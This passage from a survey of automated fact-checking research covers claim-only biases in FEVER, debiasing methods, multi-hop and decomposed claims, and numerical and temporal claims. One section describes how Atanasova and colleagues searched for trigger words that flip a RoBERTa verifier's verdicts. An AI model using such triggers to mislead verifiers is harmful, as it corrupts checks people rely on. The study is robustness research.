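A model given only the claim has to return the same verdict both times the claim appears. The correct verdicts are opposite, so it gets exactly one of the two right, and therefore half of the four pairs. A model that answers from memory gets the same score, so the test detects both problems but doesn't show which one a model has. Such a model may have learned that Johnson played for the Lakers, but the invented evidence calls for the opposite verdict.

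The full set has 956 pairs, built from 239 originals that NSMN had labelled correctly. Two people checked 285 of the pairs and agreed with the stated verdicts in 94% of cases, so faulty labels can explain only a small part of the fall in accuracy:

| Verifier | Supported and refuted FEVER claims | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

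The scores in the last column are only slightly above the 50% a claim-only model would get on all the pairs, but they leave out the 239 original pairs. In the Magic Johnson example, a claim-only model would get two of the four pairs right, but only one of the three that remain without the original. If the wording usually points to the original verdict, a claim-only model would score well below half on the new pairs, so these verifiers must have used the evidence to some extent.

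Part of the fall in accuracy may come from letting the verifiers answer "not enough information", which is never correct in this test. In *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained BERT without that verdict, and it scored 72.08% on the test. That is still far below its usual accuracy, but it suggests that reliance on the claim's wording does not explain the whole loss.

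### Giving more weight to the exceptions

Schuster and colleagues tried to weaken the patterns by giving some training claims more weight than others. For example, if 83 of 100 claims with "did not" are refuted, counting each of the other 17 about nine times would reduce the refuted share to roughly 35%, close to the one third expected if the three verdicts were equally common.

A claim contains many phrases, so the weights have to balance all of them. For each phrase, the method calculates the weighted share of its most common verdict. It then looks for weights that minimize the sum of these shares, with a penalty for large weights. A training claim with extra weight α contributes (1 + α) times its usual loss.

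This raised BERT's accuracy on the new pairs by 3.3 points, to 61.6%, but lowered it on ordinary FEVER claims by 1.6 points. ESIM's accuracy rose by 3.4 points on the new pairs and fell by 4.8 on ordinary claims. Schuster and colleagues later repeated the BERT experiment five times because results on such a small test vary from run to run. BERT's average gain on the new pairs was 4.16 points, and its accuracy on ordinary claims did not fall.

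The modest gain suggests that balancing individual phrases leaves other clues in place. Later methods therefore used a model to find the clues.

### Product of experts

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, trained the verifier together with a second model that sees only the claim. During training, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each verdict:

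Combined P(verdict) = claim-only P × verifier P ÷ sum of these products over all verdicts

The verifier's loss depends on the combined probability. Suppose the claim-only model gives "refuted" 90% and each of the other two verdicts 5%, while the verifier gives "refuted" 40% and the others 30% each. The combined probability of "refuted" is about 92%. If that verdict is correct, the loss is only 0.08, so the verifier learns little from a claim whose verdict can be predicted from its wording. If the correct verdict is "supported", its combined probability is about 4% and the loss is 3.3, so the verifier learns much more. The claim-only model isn't needed after training.

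The method raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric test from 56.49% to 66.25%, and accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims did not fall.

Using a claim-only model to correct this bias requires someone to know in advance that the problem lies in the claim. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) describes a version without this requirement, which replaces the claim-only model with TinyBERT, a very small model that is given both claim and evidence, on the assumption that a weak model will learn mostly the easy patterns. Accuracy on the symmetric test rose from 55.13% to 59.95%, but accuracy on ordinary claims fell by 3.6 points.

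### CrossAug

*CrossAug* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2021) automated the four-pair construction to make training data. A language model turns a supported claim into a false one. For example, it changes "over 30 days" to "less than 10 days" in a claim about how long *Little Miss Sunshine* took to film. A program then makes the same replacement in the evidence. Pairing each claim with each version of the evidence gives four pairs, two supported and two refuted.

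The program changes the evidence only if the replacement involves at most three words, because longer replacements often produce nonsense. It also depends on finding the claim's exact words in the evidence, so it cannot easily handle a claim that paraphrases its source.

CrossAug raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric test from 58.77% to 68.90%. Adding only the new claims gave 61.00%, and adding only the changed evidence gave 67.06%. The changed evidence probably helps more because the verifier then trains on the same claim with opposite verdicts. CrossAug builds its training pairs much as Schuster and colleagues built their test, so some of the gain may come from training on pairs like those in the test.

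### Subtracting the claim-only verdict

CLEVER, the method of Xu and colleagues, leaves the training data alone and corrects the verdict afterwards. It trains one model on claims with evidence and another on claims alone, then subtracts their outputs:

Corrected output = output with evidence − α × output from the claim alone

The constant α controls the size of the correction. In one example, a claim lists Idaho among the US states that allow electrocution, where the evidence lists Virginia. The published numbers match a calculation with α = 1:

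| Verdict | With evidence | Claim alone | Difference | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 89% | 98% | −9 points | 46% |
| Refuted | 11% | 2% | +9 points | 54% |

The model with evidence would have labelled the claim "supported". But the evidence made it less confident in that label than the claim-only model was, so the subtraction changes the verdict to "refuted", which is correct.

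The same subtraction can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. With two verdicts and α = 1, the result depends only on which model gives "supported" the higher probability. If the claim-only model gives it 98% and the model with evidence gives it 97%, the final verdict is "refuted", even if the evidence clearly supports the claim. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that subtraction can also remove useful information when a claim has no misleading wording.

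CLEVER raised accuracy on the symmetric test from 72.08% to 84.73%. Xu and colleagues also report a rise from 78.05% to 90.17% on a set they call Hard, which contains only claims that a claim-only model gets wrong. Subtracting such a model's output on those claims almost always moves the verdict toward the correct one, so the symmetric test is the fairer measure. They do not report accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims, where the claim's wording usually points to the correct verdict and subtraction is most likely to reduce accuracy.

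### The repairs compared

Because the starting accuracies differ so much, the final scores of different studies are not comparable. Lee and colleagues and Xu and colleagues each tested several repairs on the same BERT model, which gives a better comparison. The table shows gains on the symmetric test in percentage points:

| Repair | Study that introduced it | Lee and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
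|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Product of experts | 9.8 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| CrossAug | 10.1 | 10.1 | 6.8 |
| CLEVER | 12.7 | – | 12.7 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, but each one gained less when other researchers retested it, except that reweighting gained nearly the same amount in the tests by Lee and colleagues. The only results that put CLEVER in the lead come from the team that invented it.

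These gains carry over poorly to claims from the 2019 contest. In tests by Lee and colleagues, CrossAug improved accuracy on those claims by 2.1 points and product of experts by 1.4. Adding paraphrased claims to the training data improved it by 2.9 points, but made almost no difference on the symmetric test. In tests by Xu and colleagues, CrossAug gained nothing on the contest claims, while product of experts gained 5.3 points and CLEVER gained 6.4 (a relative increase of about 10%). A verifier can therefore stop relying on phrases like "did not" and still fail on unfamiliar wording.

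The repairs are also hard to extend to multi-hop claims. *Causal Walk* (2024) points out that when the evidence has several parts, it is hard to generate balanced examples and to recognise which training claims contain complicated clues. Xu and colleagues report that CLEVER leads by about seven points on a set that includes multi-hop claims. But they made that set by adding 565 multi-hop claims to the 3,317 in Hard, so about 85% of it needs only one piece of evidence.

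### Two versions of a Wikipedia sentence

VitaminC, the 2021 dataset that improved verifiers on the contest claims, takes its opposite verdicts from a more natural source, revisions of Wikipedia pages. Schuster and colleagues collected about 200 million revisions. Most only correct grammar or style, so a classifier selected about 305,000 sentences whose facts seemed to have changed. Annotators confirmed a factual change in 107,056 of them.

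For example, one revision raised the reported number of Prius hybrid cars sold from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. Annotators wrote one claim that sales were below 5 million and another that they were above 5 million. The old sentence supports the first claim and refutes the second, and the new sentence does the reverse. Where a clear contradiction was impossible, one of the two verdicts could be "not enough information".

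This produced 325,724 pairs of claims and evidence. Real revisions mostly concern facts that change often, such as sales figures and case counts. To cover other subjects, annotators made another 163,180 pairs from FEVER claims using the symmetric test's method. A classifier that saw only the claims from real revisions reached 50% accuracy, no better than always answering "supported".

To test whether a verifier relies on its evidence, Schuster and colleagues replaced the evidence with a version that requires a different verdict. A small ALBERT model (a compact relative of BERT) trained on FEVER changed its verdict in only 56% of cases. Adding VitaminC to its training data raised this to 86%, while its accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims fell by less than a percentage point.

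On the symmetric test, the same model rose from 81.18% to 91.57%, and BERT rose from 73.60% to 90.73%. These results cannot go in the table above because the percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 712, the size of a newer version of the test. The gains may also be partly due to the training data, since a third of VitaminC consists of pairs made in the same way as the test. On VitaminC's real revisions, ALBERT's accuracy rose from 54.78% to 86.26%. This shows that training on FEVER alone had left the model poor at noticing small factual changes, though here too the training and test claims have the same origin.

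Schuster and colleagues also tried GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, with six worked examples in its instructions and no further training. It gave the correct verdict in 7 of the 17 published cases. It labelled a claim that Beaverton, Oregon, had "less than 90,000" inhabitants false, although the evidence put the number at 86,205. It also did not refute the claim that Turner Broadcasting owned Cartoon Network when given invented evidence that Disney was the only owner.

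GPT-3 answered "neither" in eight of its ten errors, including that one. A model that ignored the evidence and relied on memory would more likely have called the Turner claim true, so GPT-3 seems to have been cautious rather than reliant on memory. The trial was exploratory, with a few cases altered by hand, and is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

### Words that shift verdicts across many claims

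If a verifier associates certain words with a verdict, an attacker can look for those words and add them to other claims. In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) attacked a RoBERTa model trained on FEVER by searching for single words, called triggers, that change its verdict when placed in front of many different claims.

The search starts by putting "a" in front of the claims. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, so it is possible to calculate how a small change in those numbers would affect the verdict. The search then estimates the effect of every word in the vocabulary:

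Score(w) = (e(w) − e("a")) · g

Here e(w) is the list of numbers that represents word w, and g is the direction in which the loss for the desired wrong verdict increases fastest. The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. The word with the lowest score should push the model furthest towards the wrong verdict, so there is no need to test every word on every claim.

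Many of the best triggers were words like "nobody" and "neither". Adding one to a supported claim can make it false, so "refuted" becomes the correct answer and the attack fails. Atanasova and colleagues therefore added a second term to the score, based on a model that rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. Among the three best triggers for each kind of change, the number of negation words fell from 8 of 18 to 1.

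The table shows the verifier's F1, a measure of accuracy on each verdict that runs from 0 to 1, averaged over the ten best triggers:

| Attempted change of verdict | No trigger | Trigger chosen only to mislead | Trigger also chosen to keep the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported to refuted | 0.938 | 0.060 | 0.702 |
| Supported to not enough information | 0.938 | 0.611 | 0.717 |
| Refuted to supported | 0.846 | 0.749 | 0.778 |
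| Refuted to not enough information | 0.846 | 0.715 | 0.779 |
| Not enough information to refuted | 0.817 | 0.685 | 0.780 |
| Not enough information to supported | 0.817 | 0.793 | 0.821 |

The large effect in the first row mostly disappears when the trigger has to preserve the claim's meaning. Some of the difference may arise because the second search has fewer effective words to choose from, but much of the original effect probably came from claims that the trigger had made false. A noticeable weakness remains on supported claims, and a small one elsewhere.

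Putting a loose word in front of a sentence also makes it ungrammatical. To produce fluent claims, Atanasova and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write a claim from a piece of evidence and five suggested words. In training, only one of the five words came from the real claim and the others were random, so the model learned to use a word that fit and ignore the rest. For the attack, they used triggers for all five words. A program kept a claim only if it contained a trigger and a separate model confirmed its intended verdict.

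The verifier's F1 fell from 0.866 on ordinary claims to 0.635 on 156 new claims that GPT-2 wrote with the meaning-preserving triggers. It misjudged "Cyprus is a major tourist destination", although the evidence supports the claim in nearly the same words. But GPT-2's writing might have caused errors even without the triggers, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

The filter did not reliably keep the verdicts correct. When people checked the claims, their verdicts matched the intended ones with an F1 of only 0.607. One "refuted" claim, that Uganda "is against the African Great Lakes region", can hardly be given a verdict. The faulty labels do not necessarily undermine the verifier's score, however. Atanasova and colleagues planned 52 claims for each verdict but report results for 67, 28 and 61 claims, which suggests that they scored the verifier against the corrected verdicts.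 The method can therefore find claims that expose errors, but people still have to check the verdicts.

Adding VitaminC to FEVER training data helps some models more than others on claims that contain triggers. On 186 such claims, it raised the accuracy of a large ALBERT model from 32.80% to 65.59%, but BERT's only from 69.89% to 72.58%.

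## Claims whose parts must be checked together

A verifier that relies on its evidence can still give the wrong verdict if it checks only part of the claim. Columbia's conjunctions and multi-hop claims exposed this problem in 2019, but they numbered only a few hundred. *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) introduced 26,171 claims, each of which needs evidence from two, three or four Wikipedia pages.

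### How HoVer adds pages to a claim

The claims began as question-and-answer pairs from an older dataset, HotpotQA, whose questions need two pages each. Paid annotators turned each pair into a statement. To add a third page, they replaced a name in the claim with a description found on another page, and they did the same again to add a fourth. One claim about American motor racing grew like this (wording shortened):

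| Pages | Claim |
|---|---|
| Two | Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, a model introduced for 2006, in the NASCAR Sprint Cup |
| Three | The Ford Fusion was introduced for 2006. The 1997 CART rookie of the year drives it in the NASCAR Sprint Cup |
| Four | Trevor Bayne's model of car was introduced for 2006. The 1997 CART rookie of the year drives it in the NASCAR Sprint Cup |

Each replacement removes a search term. The last version names neither the Ford Fusion nor Carpentier, so a system has to identify both before it can look up their pages.

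Annotators created false claims by negating true ones or making them more specific or more general, and programs created others by swapping words and names. Jiang and colleagues made sure that 60% of the negated claims they kept contain no explicit negation, to keep words like "not" from revealing the verdict.

HoVer's annotators had trouble telling refuted claims from those with too little evidence. For example, a claim might say that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, while the evidence describes a 2010 film of his by an English director. Bale could have made another film that year, so the evidence does not refute the claim. When another annotator relabelled 100 claims, only 63% of the labels matched. Merging the two verdicts into "not supported" raised agreement to 90%, and HoVer uses only the labels "supported" and "not supported".

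### Scores from 2020 to 2026

Jiang and colleagues tested a keyword search and a BERT verifier trained on HoVer:

| Measure | Two pages | Three pages | Four pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All needed pages in the top 5 results | 42.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| All needed pages in the top 100 results | 80.0% | 39.2% | 15.6% |
| BERT's correct verdicts, evidence supplied | 79.8% | 83.5% | 78.6% |
| BERT's correct verdicts, claim only | 57.5% | 67.7% | 63.6% |
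| People's correct verdicts, evidence supplied | 92.6% | 88.4% | 87.2% |

The search gets worse quickly as claims require more pages, but BERT's verdicts show no steady decline when it is given the evidence. In the complete system, one version of the verifier gave the correct verdict for 73.7% of claims. But the system gave the correct verdict and also returned a relevant sentence from every needed page for only 14.5% of claims. People did both for 81% of a sample of 100 claims.

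Many of those correct verdicts therefore rested on incomplete evidence, which is risky because a verifier may not detect the gap. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) tested this by removing one step of the evidence for HoVer claims. One verifier had learned the label "not enough information" from examples with placeholder text in place of evidence. It detected none of the gaps and labelled 43% of the claims "supported". Training on incomplete evidence reduced that share to 10%. Nobody checked by hand that the remaining evidence was insufficient, so the figures are approximate.

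Recent systems mostly prompt language models instead of training a verifier on HoVer. *ReflectFact* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best results with the evidence supplied, with an F1 (averaged over the two verdicts) of 83.3% on two-page claims, 76.9% on three-page claims and 73.7% on four-page claims. The drop after two pages is common. *Trification* (2025) reports a gap of 8.71 points between two and three pages, but only 0.19 between three and four.

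On three- and four-page claims, these scores are lower than those of the 2020 BERT model on the same development set. Accuracy and F1 are slightly different measures, but the set is balanced, so that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap. BERT was trained on 18,171 HoVer claims, and its claim-only score suggests it could learn their patterns. ReflectFact used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so current models may score higher.

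Larger models also make many errors on such claims. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), OpenAI's o3 gave the correct verdict on 65.0% of complex claims from HoVer and a similar dataset, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 66.5%.

### Splitting a claim, step by step

The pointer networks in Columbia's repaired system chose evidence for a claim as a whole. Most newer systems split the claim first, which is known as decomposition. For the four-page claim about the Ford Fusion, the process could run as follows:

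1. **Split the claim.** It contains four statements: Bayne drives a certain model of car, that model was introduced for 2006, someone was CART's rookie of the year in 1997, and that person drives the same model in the Sprint Cup.
2. **Resolve the references.** The system looks up Bayne's car and the 1997 rookie, then puts "Ford Fusion" and "Patrick Carpentier" into the statements that depend on them.
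3. **Retrieve evidence for each part.** The second statement now leads to the page on the Ford Fusion, and the fourth to the page on Carpentier.
4. **Judge each part** against its own evidence.
5. **Combine the verdicts.** The claim is supported only if all four parts are.

ReflectFact resolves the references before splitting the claim, with a similar result. In either order, resolving a reference can hide an error. Zhao and colleagues describe a claim that mentions "a 2017 American black comedy crime film", meaning *War Dogs*, which came out in 2016. If a system replaces the description with the title, the wrong year disappears and no later step can catch it. The system has to keep the description as a part to check, like the statements about Bayne and the rookie above.

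### How errors accumulate

Suppose a system judges each part correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent. For a claim with n parts:

P(correct verdict, all parts true) = pⁿ

P(correct verdict, one part false) = 1 − (1 − p) × pⁿ⁻¹

The first formula requires every part to be judged correctly. The second is more forgiving because the system rejects the claim if it judges any part to be false. It wrongly accepts the claim only if it misses the false part and makes no mistake on the others. With p = 90%:

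| Parts | Supported claim | Claim with one false part | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 81.0% | 91.0% | 86.0% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 92.7% | 79.2% |
| 8 | 43.0% | 95.2% | 69.1% |

With four parts, 2.7 of the 92.7 percentage points come from lucky cases in which the system misses the false part but wrongly rejects a true one. To get 90% of supported four-part claims right, the system would have to judge each part correctly 97.4% of the time.

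In practice, errors are often related. If the system identifies the wrong car, it may misjudge three of the four statements about the Ford Fusion. When errors fall on the same claim, the system misjudges fewer supported claims than it would if the same number of errors were independent.

Splitting a claim improves accuracy only if the parts are sufficiently easier to judge than the whole. On a balanced set of four-part claims, a system that judges 90% of the parts correctly would be less accurate than a verifier that judges 80% of the whole claims correctly.

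### Checking with and without splitting

Hu, Long and Wang (2024) compared the two approaches in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, using three verifiers and three ways of splitting. They accepted a text if the harmonic mean of its parts' scores (the number of parts divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals) exceeded 0.5, rather than requiring every part to pass. This protects true claims from a single mistake, but it can also let a false part through. For example, three parts scoring 0.95 and one scoring 0.30 have a harmonic mean of 0.62, so the claim passes.

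The table shows results for FactScore, the method that usually splits claims into the smallest parts. The rejection rates are calculated from the published balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two shares.

| Verifier and texts | Parts per text | Supported texts accepted | Unsupported texts rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, Wikipedia claims | 3.9 | 47% → 48% | 63% → 66% | 54.8% → 56.9% |
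| MiniCheck, Wikipedia claims | 3.9 | 73% → 53% | 87% → 89% | 80.0% → 71.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, political claims | 4.0 | 65% → 35% | 51% → 81% | 58.4% → 58.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ChatGPT answers | 8.7 | 79% → 47% | 52% → 68% | 65.3% → 57.9% |
| MiniCheck, ChatGPT answers | 8.7 | 38% → 81% | 75% → 32% | 56.8% → 56.3% |

Splitting made the system stricter in the middle three rows, as expected from the arithmetic. With political claims, that was almost its only effect. The share of supported claims the system accepted fell by 30 percentage points, and the share of unsupported claims it rejected rose by 29.

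The last row shows the opposite. MiniCheck compares a text with one search result at a time and keeps the best score, so a long answer passes only if a single result supports all of it. Splitting the answer lets different results support different parts. The harmonic mean then probably let through many answers that contained a false part.

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting helps weak verifiers and long texts, and tends to hurt strong verifiers on short claims. They express the trade-off as a condition, where A is the verifier's accuracy and the noise terms are the chances of an error in retrieval or splitting:

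A(parts) × (1 − noise with splitting) > A(whole text) × (1 − noise without splitting)

They did not measure the noise, so the condition explains their results without predicting new ones. However, the results of a test on 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences are consistent with it. For single sentences, F1 was highest without splitting (0.94) and fell to 0.85 when they were split into nine parts. For nine-sentence texts, F1 rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

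Other comparisons are also mixed. *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper that introduced the verifier, reports that splitting claims barely changed GPT-4's results, at two to four times the cost. Zhao and colleagues tested two older splitting methods, HiSS and Factcheck-GPT, using GPT-4o-mini with the evidence supplied. On HoVer, these methods scored 68.2% and 71.3%, below the 74.1% the same model scored without splitting. On EX-FEVER, another set of multi-hop claims, both scored about four points higher than the model without splitting.

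ReflectFact beat the model that did not split claims on both datasets, but it also has the model re-examine each reasoning step. Without that check, its lead shrank to about one point on HoVer claims that need evidence from three or four pages.

### Errors that splitting adds

Hu and colleagues looked at texts that a system judged correctly only when it did not split them, and identified four kinds of error:

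- **Lost context.** One claim says that France cancelled Pakistani citizens' visas because of Imran Khan's criticism of President Macron. The parts mention the cancelled visas but not the reason, so a system could verify them all without checking the cause.
- **Vague references.** "The bacterium was discovered in 1882" no longer says which bacterium.
- **Too many parts.** An answer about a Russian fighter jet produced parts such as "I am an AI language model".
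- **Changed meaning.** From a claim that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank, a model produced parts stating that they did not. The parts are true, so a system would accept the false claim.

Some of these errors are easy to prevent. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends discarding any part that the original claim does not support, which would remove the statements about Marcos and Rizal. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o review the parts and rewrite them where necessary. This raised GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% it reached without splitting. GPT-4o could also decide to leave a text whole, so part of the gain may come from splitting less.

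Even well-made parts are of little use without suitable evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts, and annotators marked the evidence and verdict for each part. A language model then judged the whole claims:

| Information given to the model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim and its evidence | 0.564 |
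| Parts with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Parts with the model's own verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Parts with the model's own verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

The model did best when people selected the evidence and supplied the verdicts. When it used its own verdicts and each part had its own evidence, the gain was about half as large, though results varied between runs. When all the evidence was repeated for each part, the model did much worse than when it checked the whole claim. Akhter and colleagues also tested parts without verdicts on a general fact-checking dataset, again repeating all the evidence. F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688.

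### Claims that are right about their main point

A checker that doesn't split a claim into parts may check only the most prominent part and accept the whole claim if the evidence supports that part. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) write in *When Verification Fails* that most tests cannot detect this shortcut because their false claims are wrong about the most prominent part. They therefore built what they call compositionally infeasible claims, in which the evidence supports the most prominent part but contradicts a less prominent one.

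For example, one breast cancer trial is open only to Japanese women with tumours larger than 2 cm. A claim about it gives the correct disease and tumour size but says that women can enrol "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background".

To make such claims, GPT-5-mini started from a true claim and listed five facts from the evidence, three statements that combine these facts, and three conclusions that combine the statements. It then altered one statement or conclusion and wrote a claim based on the altered version. One of the researchers checked all 685 results and kept 583. The instructions required claims that no single sentence could refute, but the rule about Japanese women alone refutes the example. Some of the claims may therefore test whether a model overlooks a detail rather than whether it can combine facts.

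Liu, Rao and colleagues tested eight commercial models, giving them the evidence directly so that no search was involved. The evidence consisted of clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. The first three columns show how often each model accepted false claims, first ordinary ones and then compositionally infeasible ones. The last column shows how often each model rejected ordinary true claims, averaged over the three kinds of evidence.

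| Model | Trial reports | Tables | Charts | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6% → 11% | 7% → 9% | 8% → 12% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% → 14% | 8% → 11% | 5% → 17% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% → 15% | 10% → 13% | 9% → 14% | 35% |
| GPT-5-mini | 9% → 15% | 8% → 18% | 16% → 27% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% → 18% | 9% → 17% | 9% → 24% | 28% |
| o4-mini | 9% → 23% | 12% → 23% | 12% → 37% | 17% |
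| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 13% → 26% | 11% → 26% | 13% → 39% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15% → 27% | 19% → 33% | 41% → 49% | 35% |

With all three kinds of evidence, every model accepted more of the new claims than of the ordinary false ones. Each test used about 200 claims, so the smallest differences could be chance, but chance could not explain an increase in all 24 comparisons. The new claims tend to be longer, but making ordinary false claims longer and more formal did not have the same effect. The gap also persisted in larger models. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model family, rejected 93.6% of ordinary false claims about trials but only 73.4% of the new ones.

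### Reasoning or a lower threshold

A model can accept too many false claims because it cannot tell them from true ones, or because it requires too little support before it answers "supported". A standard measure from signal detection theory separates the two:

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that cannot tell true from false has a d′ of zero however readily it accepts claims. These values follow from the published results for ordinary true claims and compositionally infeasible ones:

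| Model | Trial reports | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash are almost equally good at telling true claims from false ones. Gemini accepted about twice as many false claims, mostly because its threshold for accepting a claim is lower. Thresholds don't explain all the differences between models, since GPT-5.4 is better than both at telling the claims apart and GPT-4o-mini is clearly worse.

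Liu, Rao and colleagues reached the same conclusion about Claude and Gemini by changing Gemini's instructions. Gemini accepted fewer false claims when told to accept a claim only if the evidence explicitly supported every part, and fewer still when told to split the claim first. But it also rejected more true claims, and its results became more like Claude's. Even with the strictest instructions, it was worse at rejecting the new claims than ordinary false ones.

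Splitting a claim into parts sometimes made Gemini stricter, but made it more lenient when the instructions were to reject a claim only if the evidence contradicts it. In both cases, splitting strengthened the effect of the instructions.

The researchers also gave the models some of the statements used to build the claims. Adding the five basic facts brought no consistent improvement, so finding the facts was probably not the main difficulty. Adding the combined statements helped somewhat, and adding the conclusions as well brought accuracy close to its maximum for trials and tables. The researchers infer that models have the facts but fail to combine them. However, each false claim contradicts one of the combined statements or conclusions, so supplying the correct version comes close to supplying the answer.

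The threshold may also vary with the type of claim. The models accepted true claims with several connected parts more often than ordinary true claims, so some of the extra false claims they accepted may reflect a general readiness to accept this kind of claim rather than poor reasoning. The d′ values cannot separate these two causes because they compare the false claims with ordinary true claims. Training an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on claims with connected parts made it reject claims more broadly but did not improve its reasoning.

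## Claims about dates, order and quantities

Compound claims often relate events in time, and a system that checks each event separately can find that all of them happened but miss that the claim is false. *ChronoFact* (Barik, Hsu and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a claim that Yossi Yona, an Israeli professor, began a PhD and became a professor before he joined the Left Camp of Israel, a political party. All three events happened, but according to Wikipedia he joined the party while at university, so the claim is false.

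### Four tasks in temporal reasoning

Temporal reasoning includes ordering events and the simpler task of interpreting date expressions. To check the claim that Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon in the late 1960s, for example, a system has to know that "late 1960s" includes 1969.

Checking a claim can also require arithmetic with dates. Wikipedia says Neil Armstrong was born in August 1930 and walked on the moon in July 1969. Subtracting the years gives an age of 39, but the claim that he was 38 when he walked on the moon is true, because he hadn't yet had his birthday that year. Columbia's 2019 date claims mostly tested reading and this kind of arithmetic.

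A system also has to identify the time a claim refers to. The claim "Angela Merkel is the chancellor of Germany" was true in June 2017, the date of FEVER's copy of Wikipedia, and has been false since she left office in December 2021. A system that reads that copy will still label the claim as supported, which FEVER's rules count as correct, while a system that searches today's web would label it as refuted and be marked wrong.

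*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, notes that no accepted formalism exists for the period a claim covers. Its example, "unemployment is falling", does not specify which months it covers or which revision of the statistics should decide the matter. Freezing the evidence settles this for a test, but in everyday use the problem arises with every present-tense claim.

### Six ways to alter a number

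Dates are not the only numbers that cause errors. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, took claims from QuanTemp, a collection of real claims from fact-checking websites that contain quantities or dates. They kept only the verdicts "true" and "false", used a program to find the numbers, and altered them in six ways:

| Alteration | Original | Value kept | Value changed |
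|---|---|---|---|
| Numeration (digits to words) | fell to 3.5% | fell to three point five percent | fell to thirty-five percent |
| Approximation | matched 50 years | matched about 50 years | matched about 5 years |
| Range | over 30 million filed | over 25–35 million filed | over 10–15 million filed |
| Random replacement | fell by 12 points | – | fell by 47 points |
| Negation | earnings of 5% | – | earnings of −5% |
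| Masking | rate of 3.5% | – | rate of #### |

Changing the value makes a true claim false, and the rules treat a false claim as still false after its number is changed. The test set has 879 original claims and 5,296 altered ones. Each comes with its evidence, typically an article of about 535 words, so the test doesn't involve searching for evidence.

Some of the labels are doubtful. If over 30 million people filed, it is literally true that over 10–15 million did, but the rules label that version false. A range can also make a false claim true, as it could in Columbia's set. Masking is the oddest case, because a claim with its figure hidden can't be checked, and in FEVER it would be labelled "not enough information" rather than false.

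The main model was Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters. Aarnes and Setty trained it with QLoRA, a method that leaves the model's existing weights fixed and learns a small addition to them:

New weights = W + B × A

If W is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, B is 4,096 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,096. Training then adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The next table shows how often different versions of the model recognised that an altered claim had become false. Every training set with altered claims also includes an equal number of unaltered ones.

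| Training claims | Numeration | Approximation | Range | Random | Negation | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 87.0% | 27.3% | 8.9% |
| Unaltered only | 7.4% | 8.6% | 9.5% | 12.5% | 7.7% | 5.6% |
| Numeration | 97.2% | 93.5% | 95.8% | 96.8% | 7.7% | 21.8% |
| Random | 76.9% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 97.7% | 26.9% | 58.8% |
| Masking | 17.6% | 24.5% | 26.3% | 39.4% | 26.9% | 100% |
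| All kinds except the one tested | 62.0% | 97.8% | 95.3% | 94.0% | 67.3% | 13.4% |
| All six kinds | 96.3% | 95.7% | 95.8% | 99.5% | 98.1% | 100% |

Training on unaltered claims gave far worse results than no training. The resulting model accepted about 96% of altered claims that were still true and about 91% of those that had become false, so whether the number was correct hardly affected its verdict. Aarnes and Setty conclude that ordinary training teaches a model to confirm a claim's surface form. On ordinary claims, a model may be able to predict the verdict from the topic, the claim's style or the article's tone, none of which the alterations change. Verifiers trained on FEVER learned a similar shortcut, using phrases like "did not" to predict the verdict.

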